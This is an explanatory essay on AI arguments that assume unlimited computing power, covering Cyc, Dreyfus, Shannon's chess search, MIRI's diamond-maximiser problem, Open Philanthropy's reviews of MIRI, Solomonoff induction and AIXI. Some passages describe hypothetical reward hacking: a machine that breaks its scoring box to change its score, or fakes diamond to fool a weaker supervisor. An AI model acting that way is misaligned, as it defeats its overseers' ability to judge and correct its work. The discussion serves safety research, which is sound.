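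Lenat thought that programs were brittle because each had information about only one subject. A medical program, for example, might diagnose a rusty car with measles. A program with enough general knowledge could rule this out because cars don't catch measles. He thought people would have to enter facts by hand only until the program could understand ordinary text well enough to learn by reading.

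This claim, that the program will become able to educate itself once it has enough knowledge, has the same form as a claim about unlimited computing power. A failure with one particular amount doesn't refute either kind of claim. But Lenat did give figures, estimating in 1986 that the project would need about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. The initial plan was for about ten years.

By 2017 Cyc contained more than 24 million rules and other statements, and its builders had put in well over a thousand person-years. The two totals don't count quite the same things, but the project had clearly far exceeded the original estimate. Lenat's company had found commercial and government customers for Cyc. But nobody had shown it acquiring general knowledge by reading, as planned, and people were still entering statements by hand.

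The outcome shows that the estimate was wrong. Some larger amount of hand-written knowledge might still be enough, but after a hundredfold increase, that claim needs better support than it had in 1986. Cyc also ran into Lighthill's problem, because a general theorem prover was too slow to search so many statements. The engineers therefore added more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules, each designed to answer one kind of question quickly.

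### Dreyfus and the first step

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that any of this was progress towards intelligence. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he described a pattern in which a program succeeds early on a simple task, its builders predict rapid progress, and the work then stalls on anything harder. He thought this happened because human skill depends on a body and on a practical familiarity with situations, which nobody can write down as explicit rules.

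Dreyfus called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Someone who describes an early result as a first step towards intelligence has already assumed that more steps of the same kind will get there. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey does get steadily closer to the moon, but only until it reaches the top of the tree.

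Minsky's survey is open to the charge, since it calls the programs of 1961 "our first steps". Most claims about unlimited computing are too, because the people who make them start with a program that does something small and say it needs only more computing power to do something great.

AI researchers replied fiercely. In 1968 Seymour Papert wrote a memo subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*, accusing Dreyfus of misunderstanding the programs he criticised. Dreyfus had emphasised the weakness of chess programs, and in 1967 one of them had beaten him. The loss embarrassed him but didn't refute the argument about first steps, because a program can improve at chess without getting any closer to general intelligence.

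A better reply is that projects that succeed also begin with small steps, and the monkey comparison gives us no way to distinguish those steps from ones that lead to failure. Dreyfus's argument shows that early success is weak evidence of later success. The much stronger conclusion that the later steps are impossible depends on his separate argument about bodies and skill. Programs now hold conversations, translate and write software at a level he gave no reason to expect, though most of them learned from examples instead of following hand-written rules.

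A rocket engineer, unlike the monkey, has a theory of how to get the rest of the way to the moon. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation that relates the speed a rocket can reach to its exhaust speed and the share of its weight that is fuel. Anyone who later flew a small rocket could use the equation to work out what a larger one would need to reach the moon. Moravec at least tried to make such a calculation for computing power, whereas the researcher in Ashley's example offers none for the semantic network.

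### How the suspicion arose

By the 1980s, computer scientists had good reasons to distrust large claims about AI. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. The inventors of general schemes had published schedules they could not keep. Programs had labels such as "understand", and anyone who read the code could see how little it did to justify them. *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a later opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, still draws lessons from the early days of AI. It includes a section on a system that "understood" drawings and text, with the quotation marks in the heading.

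None of the GOFAI texts discussed here makes the boast Ashley describes, that a semantic network would be intelligent on a computer too large to build. Minsky did imagine a computer made from the whole galaxy, but he used it to show that exhaustive search would fail. Ashley's example is historically unfair to the founders, though it does combine two faults that their own colleagues complained about, an undefined network and an imagined improvement.

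Yudkowsky made the accusation more generally in a draft that he later discarded. He wrote that some computer scientists are tempted to exaggerate how much their algorithms solve. He said this leads to analyses that assume unlimited computing power and may shed little light on the real problem, but that their authors praise as nearly complete solutions "but for some drudge-work of mere computation". He named no one in the draft, so we can't check how common the practice was. He thought it reasonable for readers to be suspicious of such analyses and to examine them closely. The founders' own papers would hold up well, because McCarthy and Minsky said plainly that the computation was the hard part.

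## What a conceptual solution is, and whether having one helps

McCarthy and Minsky could treat exhaustive search as obvious because mathematicians before them had worked out what machines can do. In 1836, a clever person could think hard about chess and still conclude that no machine would ever play it, whatever its size or speed.

### Poe's case against the chess machine

In the early 1770s, the inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen exhibited a mechanical man in robes and a turban that sat at a cabinet and played chess. It became known as the Turk, toured Europe, and beat Benjamin Franklin, among others, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Debunking the Mechanical Turk Helped Set Edgar Allan Poe on the Path*. Poe saw a later owner, Johann Maelzel, exhibit it in Richmond, Virginia. In an essay published in April 1836, he correctly concluded that a man was hiding inside.

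One of Poe's arguments, which History of Information reprints, compares the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. In arithmetic, the data determine the first step and each step determines the next until the answer is reached, so gears can carry out the calculation. But in chess, Poe wrote, "no one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other", and the next move becomes less certain as the game goes on. Even if the Turk's own moves followed a fixed course, the opponent's free choices would interrupt it. Poe thought this was as good as a mathematical proof that a mind controlled the Turk.

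Poe had noticed a real difficulty, the combinatorial explosion, but he wrongly thought that the machine has to predict its opponent's next move. It only needs a rule that gives a reply to any move. The position determines the list of legal moves, and a rule such as "play the first move on the list" then determines the choice as strictly as arithmetic determines a sum. A machine following that rule would play terribly, but it would still refute Poe's claim that a machine couldn't play at all.

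Poe also pointed out that the Turk sometimes lost. In the original text in the *Southern Literary Messenger*, he says that a pure machine "would always win", because once someone had found a method for playing a game, extending it to beat every opponent would be no harder in principle. Shannon (1950) calls this a non sequitur in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, and he is right about any machine that people could build. But Poe was nearly right if we ignore limits on computing power. Shannon's own method for perfect play applies one rule to every position, and a machine that uses the same rule but can't look as far ahead will sometimes lose.

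### Working backward from the end of the game

Shannon describes a device by Torres y Quevedo that, by 1914, could force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king, an ending simple enough to play by explicit rules. Mathematicians have proved that in every position of the full game, either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. The theorem gives no practical way to find out which is true of a given position.

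Shannon's method is to follow every line of play to its end and then work backward. The table shows a tiny game in which White moves once, Black replies once, and the game ends.

| White's move | Result for White after reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | What White can count on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Win | Loss | Win | Loss |
| B | Draw | Win | Draw | Draw |
| C | Loss | Win | Win | Loss |

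Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so move A counts as a loss, even though two of the three replies would let White win. White should therefore play B. In a longer game, the program repeats this step, carrying results back one move at a time. It keeps the best result for White where White chooses, and the worst where Black chooses.

This also proves that the method works. The rules give the correct result for every finished game. If the results one move later are correct, so is the result the program works out from them, and so on back to the present position. The process must end, because a game is a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Shannon gives the longest possible game as 6,350 moves.

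Shannon estimates that a chess player usually has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 10³ possibilities. Forty moves by each side give (10³)⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, lines of play. He says that a machine that calculated one line every microsecond would take over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. His figures give a much longer time, about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years.

Shannon also considers a dictionary with the correct move for every position, and estimates that it would need roughly 10⁴³ entries. There are far fewer positions than lines of play because different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. A program that stored the result for each position, instead of recalculating it for every line, would still play perfectly with more than 10⁷⁰ times less work. At a billion billion positions a second, it would still need at least 3 × 10¹⁷ years, but it would be well within Lloyd's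 physical limits. Anyone who studies the hopeless method closely can find this saving by noticing that it evaluates the same positions repeatedly.

### From Shannon to Deep Blue

Most of Shannon's paper is about a program that could run on a real computer. The program looks a few moves ahead, scores each position it reaches, and works backward from the scores as if they were final results. A position's score is White's total minus Black's. Each side gets 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn, and 200 for the king, so that losing the king outweighs everything else. Each side also loses half a point for each weak pawn and gains a tenth of a point for each legal move. If White has a rook where Black has a bishop, and 35 legal moves to Black's 25, the score is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3 in White's favour.

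Shannon's type A program examines every line to a fixed depth. Looking three moves ahead for each side means evaluating about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes a move at one position per microsecond. The program would also misjudge any position in the middle of an exchange. If it stopped just after White had captured a queen, it would score White nine points ahead, even if Black was about to take White's queen in return.

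Shannon therefore preferred a type B program, which follows checks and captures until the position is quiet and drops unpromising moves early. Human masters seemed to do something similar. In one experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a master considered only 44 positions before choosing a move.

Most programmers agreed with Shannon for decades. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B programs were the most popular kind until the 1970s, when faster computers and better methods of exhaustive search helped type A programs overtake them. The most important of these methods was alpha-beta pruning, which Shannon didn't have.

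The tiny game above shows how pruning works. Suppose the program has examined A and B and has found that B guarantees a draw. It then examines C and finds that Black's first reply wins for Black. C can't be better than a loss, so the program can skip the other two replies without missing a better move, and it examines seven finished games instead of nine. Pruning helps more in larger trees. With exactly 30 moves available at every turn, looking three moves ahead for each side means 729 million final positions, but a program that always examines the strongest moves first can get the same answer from about 54,000.

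The Chess Programming Wiki's *Type A Strategy* adds that type B programs had trouble deciding which moves were safe to ignore. A program that drops a move because it looks bad may miss a winning sacrifice, whereas alpha-beta pruning drops only moves that can't affect the result.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper. It searched with alpha-beta pruning, followed some forcing lines further than others, and used custom chess chips. Shannon had also suggested special hardware, a "chess organ" in place of the computer's arithmetic unit, but thought it would be too expensive.

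### Three conditions

Shannon's method for perfect play is a conceptual solution, and Poe had nothing of the kind. Comparing them suggests three conditions:

- Someone has specified every step, so that a machine with enough time and memory could carry it out.
- Someone has stated the goal clearly enough for us to tell whether a result meets it.
- There is an argument that the procedure reaches the goal.

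"Play the best move" fails the condition about steps, and "play beautifully" fails the condition about the goal, however exact the program is. A program can meet both conditions and still lack an argument that it would achieve its goal. For example, it might try to win by always choosing the move that leaves its opponent the fewest legal replies. The steps and the goal are clear, but there is no reason to think the program would win, and it would give away its queen whenever taking the queen was the only legal reply.

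Yudkowsky, who calls conceptual solutions "unbounded solutions", describes several ways people can wrongly think they have one. In one example, a philosopher writes about an ideal chess player that knows the ideal goodness of every move, and uses a symbol for goodness so that the paper looks formal. A programmer who tries to build this player can write the parts that display the board and accept moves, and use random numbers for goodness as a placeholder. The program plays legal chess, but badly. Shannon played a few games against random moves and usually won in four or five moves. When the programmer goes back to replace the random numbers, they find that nobody has said how to calculate goodness.

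Using a symbol for a value is fine if you explain how to calculate it. Shannon, for example, writes *f*(*P*) for the value of a chess position *P*, and explains that it can be calculated exactly by working backward or estimated by counting pieces. Yudkowsky's test is whether we could write the code. Anyone can try this at a whiteboard, without a computer, so the test is useful for claims that couldn't be refuted by running a program.

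Another way to avoid a difficulty is to give it its own term in a formula. The definition of AIXI assumes that the agent affects the world only through its chosen actions and is otherwise sealed off from it. A real robot is not sealed off, and could drop an anvil on its own head. We could add a term to the theory for "the expected value of any effects on the agent's own hardware". The formula would then cover everything, but nobody could calculate the new term, so the procedure would no longer be complete. Adding a term to Shannon's piece count for everything else that matters about the position would create the same problem.

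A third failure is harder to spot because it can meet all three conditions. Suppose an agent has to decide whether to build a more capable successor, and wants to be sure that the successor will keep the agent's goals. With unlimited computing power, the agent could simulate the successor exactly and approve the design if the results were good. This would work only if the agent were larger than its successor, because it would have to contain the whole simulation. The solution therefore doesn't address the original problem, which was how an agent can trust something more capable than itself.

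Yudkowsky turns the complaint into a new requirement that the agent be able to approve a successor without predicting each of its actions. Researchers then studied agents that search without limit for proofs about their successors. These agents are just as unrealistic, but they face a real obstacle. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent proof system that includes basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so an agent can't easily prove that a successor using the same system will be reliable. Yudkowsky admits that this difficulty may come from using logic and might disappear for agents that reason with probabilities. But this solution didn't come easily, and he thinks one that comes too easily is a warning sign.

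He also warns against confusing unlimited computing power with other simplifications, such as a world that the agent knows perfectly and that waits for it to finish thinking. These assumptions are almost harmless in chess, where the rules specify exactly what every move does, the players take turns, and no move can damage the player. They are all false for a household robot, so a solution that relied on them would leave much more to do than reduce the amount of computation.

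### The argument for starting with unlimited computing power

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that researchers who want to make advanced AI safe should look for conceptual solutions where none exist. In 2015 Soares was running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, and explained its approach in an essay. The argument has three premises:

> 1. If we can't solve a problem with unlimited computing power, we can't solve it with less.
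> 2. If we can't say how we would solve it with unlimited computing power, we are confused about what solving it involves.
> 3. Removing that confusion helps us find a practical solution.

Soares's main example in the MIRI essay is a computer the size of Jupiter with an internet connection and some robotic factories. Its task is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. It may use any method and take apart anything to get the carbon. Soares wrote that nobody knew how to program it.

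He compares this with a task that we could solve by exhaustive search. An indestructible box shows the computer pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. The computer can consider every program up to some length as a theory of how the box works, discard the ones that have made wrong predictions, and give the answers that the remaining programs predict will score highest. It doesn't have to understand how these programs work, because it only needs their predicted scores. The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the search might find that the best way to get a high score is to break it open and change the scoring.

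Because the diamond machine has no score to predict, it has to look inside its theory of the world, find the carbon atoms and count the ones with the right bonds. But a program that predicts what a camera will record needn't contain anything labelled "carbon". Even if the machine found the atoms, it might later adopt a better theory in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons, and would then have to work out which arrangements of them count as diamond. By our three conditions, the trouble begins with the goal, which we have stated clearly for people but not in terms the machine could check.

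Someone could reward the machine whenever a human supervisor saw it make diamond. Soares considers this in a footnote and objects that a supervisor much less intelligent than the machine can't always judge its work. The machine might also do better by making something that only looked like diamond to the supervisor, much as it would by breaking open the box.

### Whether more power can make a problem harder

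The premise about having less computing power seems safe, because a program that works on a small computer also works on a large one. In a comment on the MIRI essay, jacob_cannell suggested that lots of computing power might make some problems harder. Soares replied that we can always leave the extra power unused.

His reply works if the problem solver alone gets the extra power. Suppose two players try to predict each other by complete simulation. The first player's simulation must include the second player's simulation of the first, which includes another simulation of the second, and so on without end. This regress doesn't arise if one player is weaker and has to rely on rough guesses. Yudkowsky allows for the problem by giving unlimited computing power to the agent but not to its environment when he describes what researchers can already specify.

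A more serious difficulty is that "solve" can mean two things. If it means having a program that works, a practical solution is automatically a solution for unlimited computing power. If it means having a conceptual solution, with an argument that it works, the premise is false, because engineers can build something that works before anyone can explain why. The argument depends on both meanings. It starts from the fact that nobody can state and justify a solution, and concludes that people who only want a working program will have trouble.

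Another reader objected that imagining unlimited computing power may lead researchers to ask the wrong questions. One such question, what happens when the machine's true theory contains no carbon atoms, arises for a machine that has a single complete theory. A machine with limited resources would use several models, some coarse and some detailed, and switch between them depending on whether more precision was worth the extra computation. Its designers would have to connect "carbon" in one model to the right particles in another. This objection corrects the original problem more than it refutes it, because the machine still needs a way to keep the same goal when it changes models, but experiments seem more likely to help with the corrected version.

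### Whether being unable to state a solution shows confusion

Poe couldn't state a solution because he misunderstood the problem, but people can also get stuck because they lack data. People understand the task of telling photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, but nobody can write down explicit rules for it. With unlimited computing power and enough labelled photographs, a machine could try every short program and keep the ones that gave the right labels. The premise is more plausible if the machine can use any data we could realistically collect.

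The reader jacob_cannell thought the diamond problem might be like this. On his view, "diamond" is a pattern in the human mind that depends on everything else we know about the world, so the hard part is getting a large share of that knowledge into the machine. Soares could accept this and still ask how the machine would use the knowledge. Labelled photographs of diamonds wouldn't be enough, because a program that learned to recognise whatever people label as diamond would also accept a good fake.

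### Whether removing the confusion helps

Chess supports the third premise. Alpha-beta pruning is a shortcut through the search that Shannon described, and it would be hard to invent, or to prove correct, without first understanding that search. Sorting by trying every order is a counterexample, because merge sort is not a shortcut through the list of possible orders. A conceptual solution helps most when the practical method keeps its structure, but people often can't tell beforehand whether it will, and even Shannon favored the wrong type of chess program.

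His paper did, however, offer a practical method alongside the one that people couldn't run. Solomonoff didn't offer one, and his method is harder to scale down to the computing power we have. A chess program that looks only three moves ahead can still count the pieces and play tolerably, but a search limited to programs short enough for us to test leaves out almost every program long enough to describe anything complicated.

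The most important case is neural networks, which learned to recognise images and use language without anyone deriving them from a conceptual solution. In a footnote to the MIRI essay, Soares describes deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, as a powerful tool for problems that we already knew how to solve by brute force. He may be right, since the method for the indestructible box would also work for questions about a conversation. But this shows only that a conceptual solution existed, while the premise is that having one helps.

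Soares offers some evidence that it did. He says DeepMind's founders named Legg's thesis, which describes how to solve such problems in principle, as one of four signs that the time was right to start work on general AI. Legg was one of those founders, so this is partly a judgement about his own work, but it suggests that the theory encouraged people who went on to build important systems.

Soares and jacob_cannell also disagreed about the history of expert systems, which are programs that apply hand-written rules. Soares said that their builders could have claimed in the 1970s that the world was too messy for anything better, but that Judea Pearl and others then worked out how to represent uncertain knowledge as a network of probabilities, which replaced a whole class of improvised methods. jacob_cannell answered that Pearl's networks had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such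 as medical diagnosis. He said that in most others, including speech recognition and computer vision, complicated hand-built systems had survived until neural networks replaced them.

The MIRI essay also cites Turing and Alonzo Church, who developed a theory of computation before there were computers to run it on, and Andrey Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its modern foundations. These are impressive successes, but we can't infer from them how often such projects fail. Probability is also a mixed example, because gamblers and insurers had been calculating odds for centuries before Kolmogorov published his axioms in 1933.

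Soares also wants a conceptual solution so that he can know when a program will fail. He describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. One circuit oscillated without the capacitors that a human engineer would rely on. It had turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio receiver and was amplifying a signal from a nearby computer. The circuit passed its test, but it would have stopped working if somebody had moved the computer. Anyone who wanted an argument that the circuit would oscillate, and not just a successful test, would have had to find out about the radio signal.

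The argument that a conceptual solution helps is stronger for safety than for capability. A company that wants a better chess program can try things and keep what works. But if a single failure could be disastrous, trial and error is a poor way to learn about it. Even for safety, a conceptual solution would help only if it applied to the systems people actually built.

### What the reviewers thought

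In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy evaluated whether MIRI's research was worth supporting. With MIRI's help, it selected five recent papers and results. It asked four technical advisers and eight outside academics for reviews, though it sent one unpublished result to only two people. Four of the five were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to statements that we could settle by calculation but haven't. For example, before anyone has calculated a very distant digit of π, it seems reasonable to give a probability of one in ten that it is a 5.

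The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though one paper was a notable exception. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because it was unsure of its own assessment and partly because MIRI had drawn attention to the risks of AI before most others.

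One reviewer objected that an algorithm listing all possible proofs takes exponential time. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replies that "we're not looking for practical algorithms". The existing ideal methods were uncomputable, so an algorithm that an ordinary computer could finish, however slowly, counted as progress. On gjm's list, this is a move from stage 1 to stage 2.

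Another reviewer worried that a guarantee about the long run does little to establish safety. A system could be certain of something false today and still meet the guarantee, as long as it would correct itself after more computation. The reviewer preferred research like the work on Q-learning, a popular method for learning from rewards. Q-learning tends to overestimate how good its options are, and researchers had found a way to reduce this bias. The new version worked better in practice. Soares agreed that such research was valuable, but expected other people to do it without MIRI's help.

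A third objection was that real AI systems would use rules of thumb, so problems about perfect logical reasoning wouldn't affect them. Soares replied that if a rule of thumb approximates something that wouldn't work, it probably won't work well either. This is not fully convincing, because an approximation can avoid a problem that the ideal version has. Soares himself notes that people manage to trust their own reasoning most of the time, and they do so without proving it consistent.

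The reviews did not surprise him much, because he had predicted that outside reviewers would most likely be lukewarm about the papers on logical uncertainty. He deserves credit for the prediction, but it also means that he would see bad reviews as little evidence against the research.

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his own assessment in 2017, after spending about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda for the 2016 review. He agreed that AIXI and similar theories were unsatisfactory, and that basic science has an outstanding record of finding important truths, but he doubted whether this research would apply to real systems. He had found no case of anyone using a complete theoretical description of an AI system to predict or fix a problem in a real one, although two accomplished researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work.

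Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that MIRI's theoretical research would significantly help if it matured while few people worked on alternatives. He lowered this to about 10% after considering other approaches, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He still wanted some of the research to continue, because few others would do it or pay for it.

Soares replied that small decisions early in a design can have lasting consequences. His example was how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, a choice from the early 1970s that still caused security flaws decades later. The example shows why early understanding would be valuable, but Dewey had mostly doubted whether this research would provide it.

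Meanwhile, researchers made progress on one of the problems that Soares had listed as open in 2015. *Logical Induction*, which MIRI announced in 2016, gives a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical conjectures before anyone has proved or disproved them. It grew out of two of the papers that the reviewers had found unimpressive. One dealt with logical relationships between statements and the other with statistical patterns. Soares says that the simple brute-force methods for the two were incompatible. Trying to combine them led to the new method. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) records a larger grant of $3.75 million over three years but repeats the earlier reservations.

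### The 2015 claims today

Some of what Soares and Yudkowsky wrote about the limits of AI is out of date. Soares said in 2015 that language processing was nowhere near a practical solution, but programs can now hold long conversations on almost any subject. Yudkowsky wrote that reasoning freely about changes to one's own code was far beyond the algorithms of the time. That may no longer be true of current algorithms, since language models now write and revise software.

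The diamond problem is harder to judge. Today somebody could connect a language model to the robotic factories and tell it to make as much diamond as possible. The model would have learned from text what diamond is, and could describe it in terms of atoms or electrons as needed. It might well make a lot of diamond. If a solution only has to be a program that might work, Soares's statement that nobody knows how to write one is much less certain than it was.

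By the three conditions, the problem is still open. Nobody has published an argument that such a model, as it became more capable, would keep pursuing diamond rather than something that merely resembled it during training. It also isn't clear what the model should do with a computer the size of Jupiter. A trained network does a fixed amount of calculation for each word it produces, so somebody would have to decide whether to use the extra power for longer reasoning, more attempts or further training, and each choice would make it a different algorithm.

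## What is proved about Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Blaine tells Ashley "we have theorems". Few people who claim that an algorithm would be intelligent given unlimited computing power can say the same. Of these claims, the ones about Solomonoff induction and AIXI have the best support, so it matters exactly what the theorems prove. The most useful theorem has a two-line proof, and we can try it out on a mixture of only three predictors.

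### A mixture of three predictors

Suppose a program has to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s. Before each bit, it gives a probability for 0 and a probability for 1. We have three simple predictors:

- Coin gives each bit 50% every time.
- Ones gives 90% to 1 every time.
- Alternator gives each bit 50% at the start, and from then on gives 90% to the opposite of the last bit.

We don't know which one to trust, so we give Coin a weight of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. The mixture's probability is the weighted average of the three. After each bit, we multiply every predictor's weight by the probability it gave to that bit, then rescale the weights so they add up to 1. The table shows what happens if the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0.

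| Actual bit | Coin's probability for it | Ones' probability | Alternator's probability | Mixture's probability | Alternator's weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 50% | 60% | 21% |
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 90% | 43% | 43% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 90% | 71% | 55% |
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 90% | 68% | 73% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 82% |
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 90% | 82% | 90% |

Log loss, a standard score for predictors, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. A probability of 50% gives a loss of one bit, 25% gives two bits, and 90% gives about 0.15 bits. Over the whole sequence, the total loss is 1.76 bits for Alternator, 6 for Coin and 10.42 for Ones. The mixture's total is 3.61 bits, which is 1.85 more than Alternator's.

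The extra loss relative to Alternator could never have exceeded 2 bits, on this sequence or any other. To see why, let ξ(x) be the probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence x. Let μᵢ(x) be the probability that predictor *i* gives to it, and wᵢ that predictor's starting weight. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives essentially this proof:

> ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + … ≥ wᵢμᵢ(x)
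>
> −log ξ(x) ≤ −log μᵢ(x) − log wᵢ

The sum can't be smaller than any one of its terms, because none is negative. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the probabilities into total losses, so the mixture's total loss exceeds predictor *i*'s by at most −log wᵢ.

Alternator's weight of 1/4 gives a limit of 2 bits. A predictor with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ gives a limit of 100 bits in total, however long the sequence is. Over a million predictions, that averages at most 0.0001 bits per prediction. These limits hold wherever the sequence comes from, but they only compare the mixture with its own members. If all the members predict badly, the mixture may too.

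### A mixture of all programs

Solomonoff put every program into the mixture. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain his weights by imagining a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, whose program comes from coin flips. Any particular 10-bit program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of coming up, and any particular 20-bit program about one in a million. Most random strings do nothing useful, but some make the machine print a sequence. Solomonoff's probability for a sequence x is the chance that the output begins with x:

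> M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

The sum leaves out copies of a program that only add unnecessary bits to the end. To get the probability of a particular next bit, we divide the probability of the sequence with that bit added by the probability of the sequence so far.

The preference for short programs follows from treating all bit strings of the same length equally. Among all 12-bit strings, a program that needs only 10 bits appears four times, because the last two bits can be anything. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that this reconciles Occam's razor with Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits. Each program in the sum has a fixed output, but M also covers random processes, because up to a constant factor it is a weighted mixture of all the probability distributions that a program could calculate, and some that a program could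 only approximate from below.

The two-line proof therefore applies. If a program for some prediction method is 1,000 bits long, Solomonoff's mixture loses at most about 1,000 bits more than that method in total, however much data they predict. Blaine claims that the mixture would predict better than Terence Tao. The theorem guarantees only that it would never do much worse than Tao, and only if a program could predict as he does.

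The guarantee becomes strong when the stream of data is long. If such a program were 10¹⁵ bits long, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the robot camera in the dialogue would take nearly three days to send that many bits, at about four billion bits a second. During that time, the comparison with Tao guarantees nothing better than guessing 50% for every bit. After a year, the mixture's average extra loss would have to be below 1% of a bit per prediction.

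Another theorem, which Solomonoff published in 1978, shows that if the data come from a computable process, his predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. If the process involves no chance and its shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the probabilities that the mixture gives to wrong bits add up to at most 693 over all time. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that this holds even for a sequence made of every 74th binary digit of π, which a person would find very hard to recognise.

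Another example is a sequence that repeats one complicated picture forever. If the picture takes a million bits to describe, the general limit allows hundreds of thousands of errors. But once the mixture has received one complete copy, a very short program can describe the rest by copying it. A more precise theorem accounts for what the mixture has already received, so its limit on future errors after that copy is very small.

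The forum post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asks what happens if the world isn't computable. Suppose an alien claims to have a device that correctly judges every statement in some powerful system of logic, which no program could do. Solomonoff's mixture assigns this claim zero probability, whereas we might assign it a tiny one. Rathmanner and Hutter's partial answer is that if any computable method predicts well in an uncomputable world, the mixture will too. No evidence could raise the claim's probability above zero, but the mixture would predict the device's answers about as well as any program could.

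### No computable predictor is universal

Solomonoff's mixture has to be uncomputable. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used the kind of argument that shows this in 1963, against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to turn inductive reasoning into a formal logic. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the argument.

For any predictor that a computer can run, we can write a program that computes the predictor's probability for each next bit and prints the less likely bit, or either bit if they are equally likely. The predictor gives every bit of this sequence a probability of at most 50%, so its log loss is at least one bit per step. The sequence is still computable, and a predictor that runs our program would have no loss.

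We can do this to the mixture of three. It starts by giving 1 a probability of 60%, so our program prints 0. The mixture then gives 1 a probability of 65%, and our program prints 0 again. The probability of 1 falls to 54%, then 51%, but it stays above 50% because Ones and Alternator both keep giving 90% to 1. Our program therefore prints 0 forever. This sequence is very simple, but the mixture always gives 0 a slightly lower probability than 1. We could add a predictor called Zeros, but that would make a new mixture, which would mispredict a different sequence in the same way.

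So no computable predictor can do well on every computable sequence. No ordinary computer can run the predictor that has the universal guarantee, although one can approach its predictions in the limit. Sterkenburg doubts that this is close enough, because we have to stop improving the estimate at some point in order to use it. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could make that decision, we can't carry out the procedure. Allowing more powerful hypothetical machines doesn't help, because the same argument applies to machines at every level of power. He concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

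The approximations can still have a partial guarantee. Suppose one includes every program of up to 1,000 bits and runs each for up to a trillion steps per prediction. By the two-line proof, its extra loss relative to each of these programs is bounded, so a sequence can defeat it forever only if every program that predicts the sequence well is longer than 1,000 bits or needs more than a trillion steps per prediction. The approximation still isn't universal, and it includes far too many programs to run.

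### The choice of universal machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Solomonoff's weights do too. A calculation that takes one line in a language designed for statistics may take a page in another. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* calls the universal machine a free parameter and asks whether this makes complexity subjective. One commenter suggests that English is biased towards explanations that involve minds, and Turing machines towards worlds made of discrete cells.

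The choice of universal machine can do only limited harm to prediction. Any universal machine can run another's programs through a translator. If the translator is 500 bits long, no program becomes more than 500 bits longer, so switching machines adds at most about 500 bits to the mixture's loss. Rathmanner and Hutter even call Solomonoff's weights "completely objective".

Sterkenburg disagrees. The translator matters less and less as sequences get longer, provided we choose the two machines first. Once we have a particular sequence, we can choose machines that differ on it by any amount we like. For example, we can make the sequence count as simple by designing a machine that prints it when given a single bit. All the data anyone has ever collected form a finite sequence, so we can't tell from the theorem alone how much the choice of machine matters for them.

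### The AIXI formula

Solomonoff's mixture only watches a sequence, whereas AIXI also has to act. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines it compactly as the optimal policy in a mixture environment, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. With a fixed last step *m*, we can write out its choice at step *t*:

> aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] × Σ(p) 2^(−length(p))

The symbols have these meanings:

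- aₜ is the action at step *t*, and "arg max" means the action that makes everything after it as large as possible.
- eₜ is what the agent receives in return, an observation together with a reward rₜ.
- rₜ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the last step.
- p is a program that could be the agent's environment. The last sum includes every p that would respond to the actions a₁ to aₘ with exactly e₁ to eₘ, so it leaves out programs that don't fit what has happened so far.
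- 2^(−length(p)) is the program's weight, as in Solomonoff's mixture.

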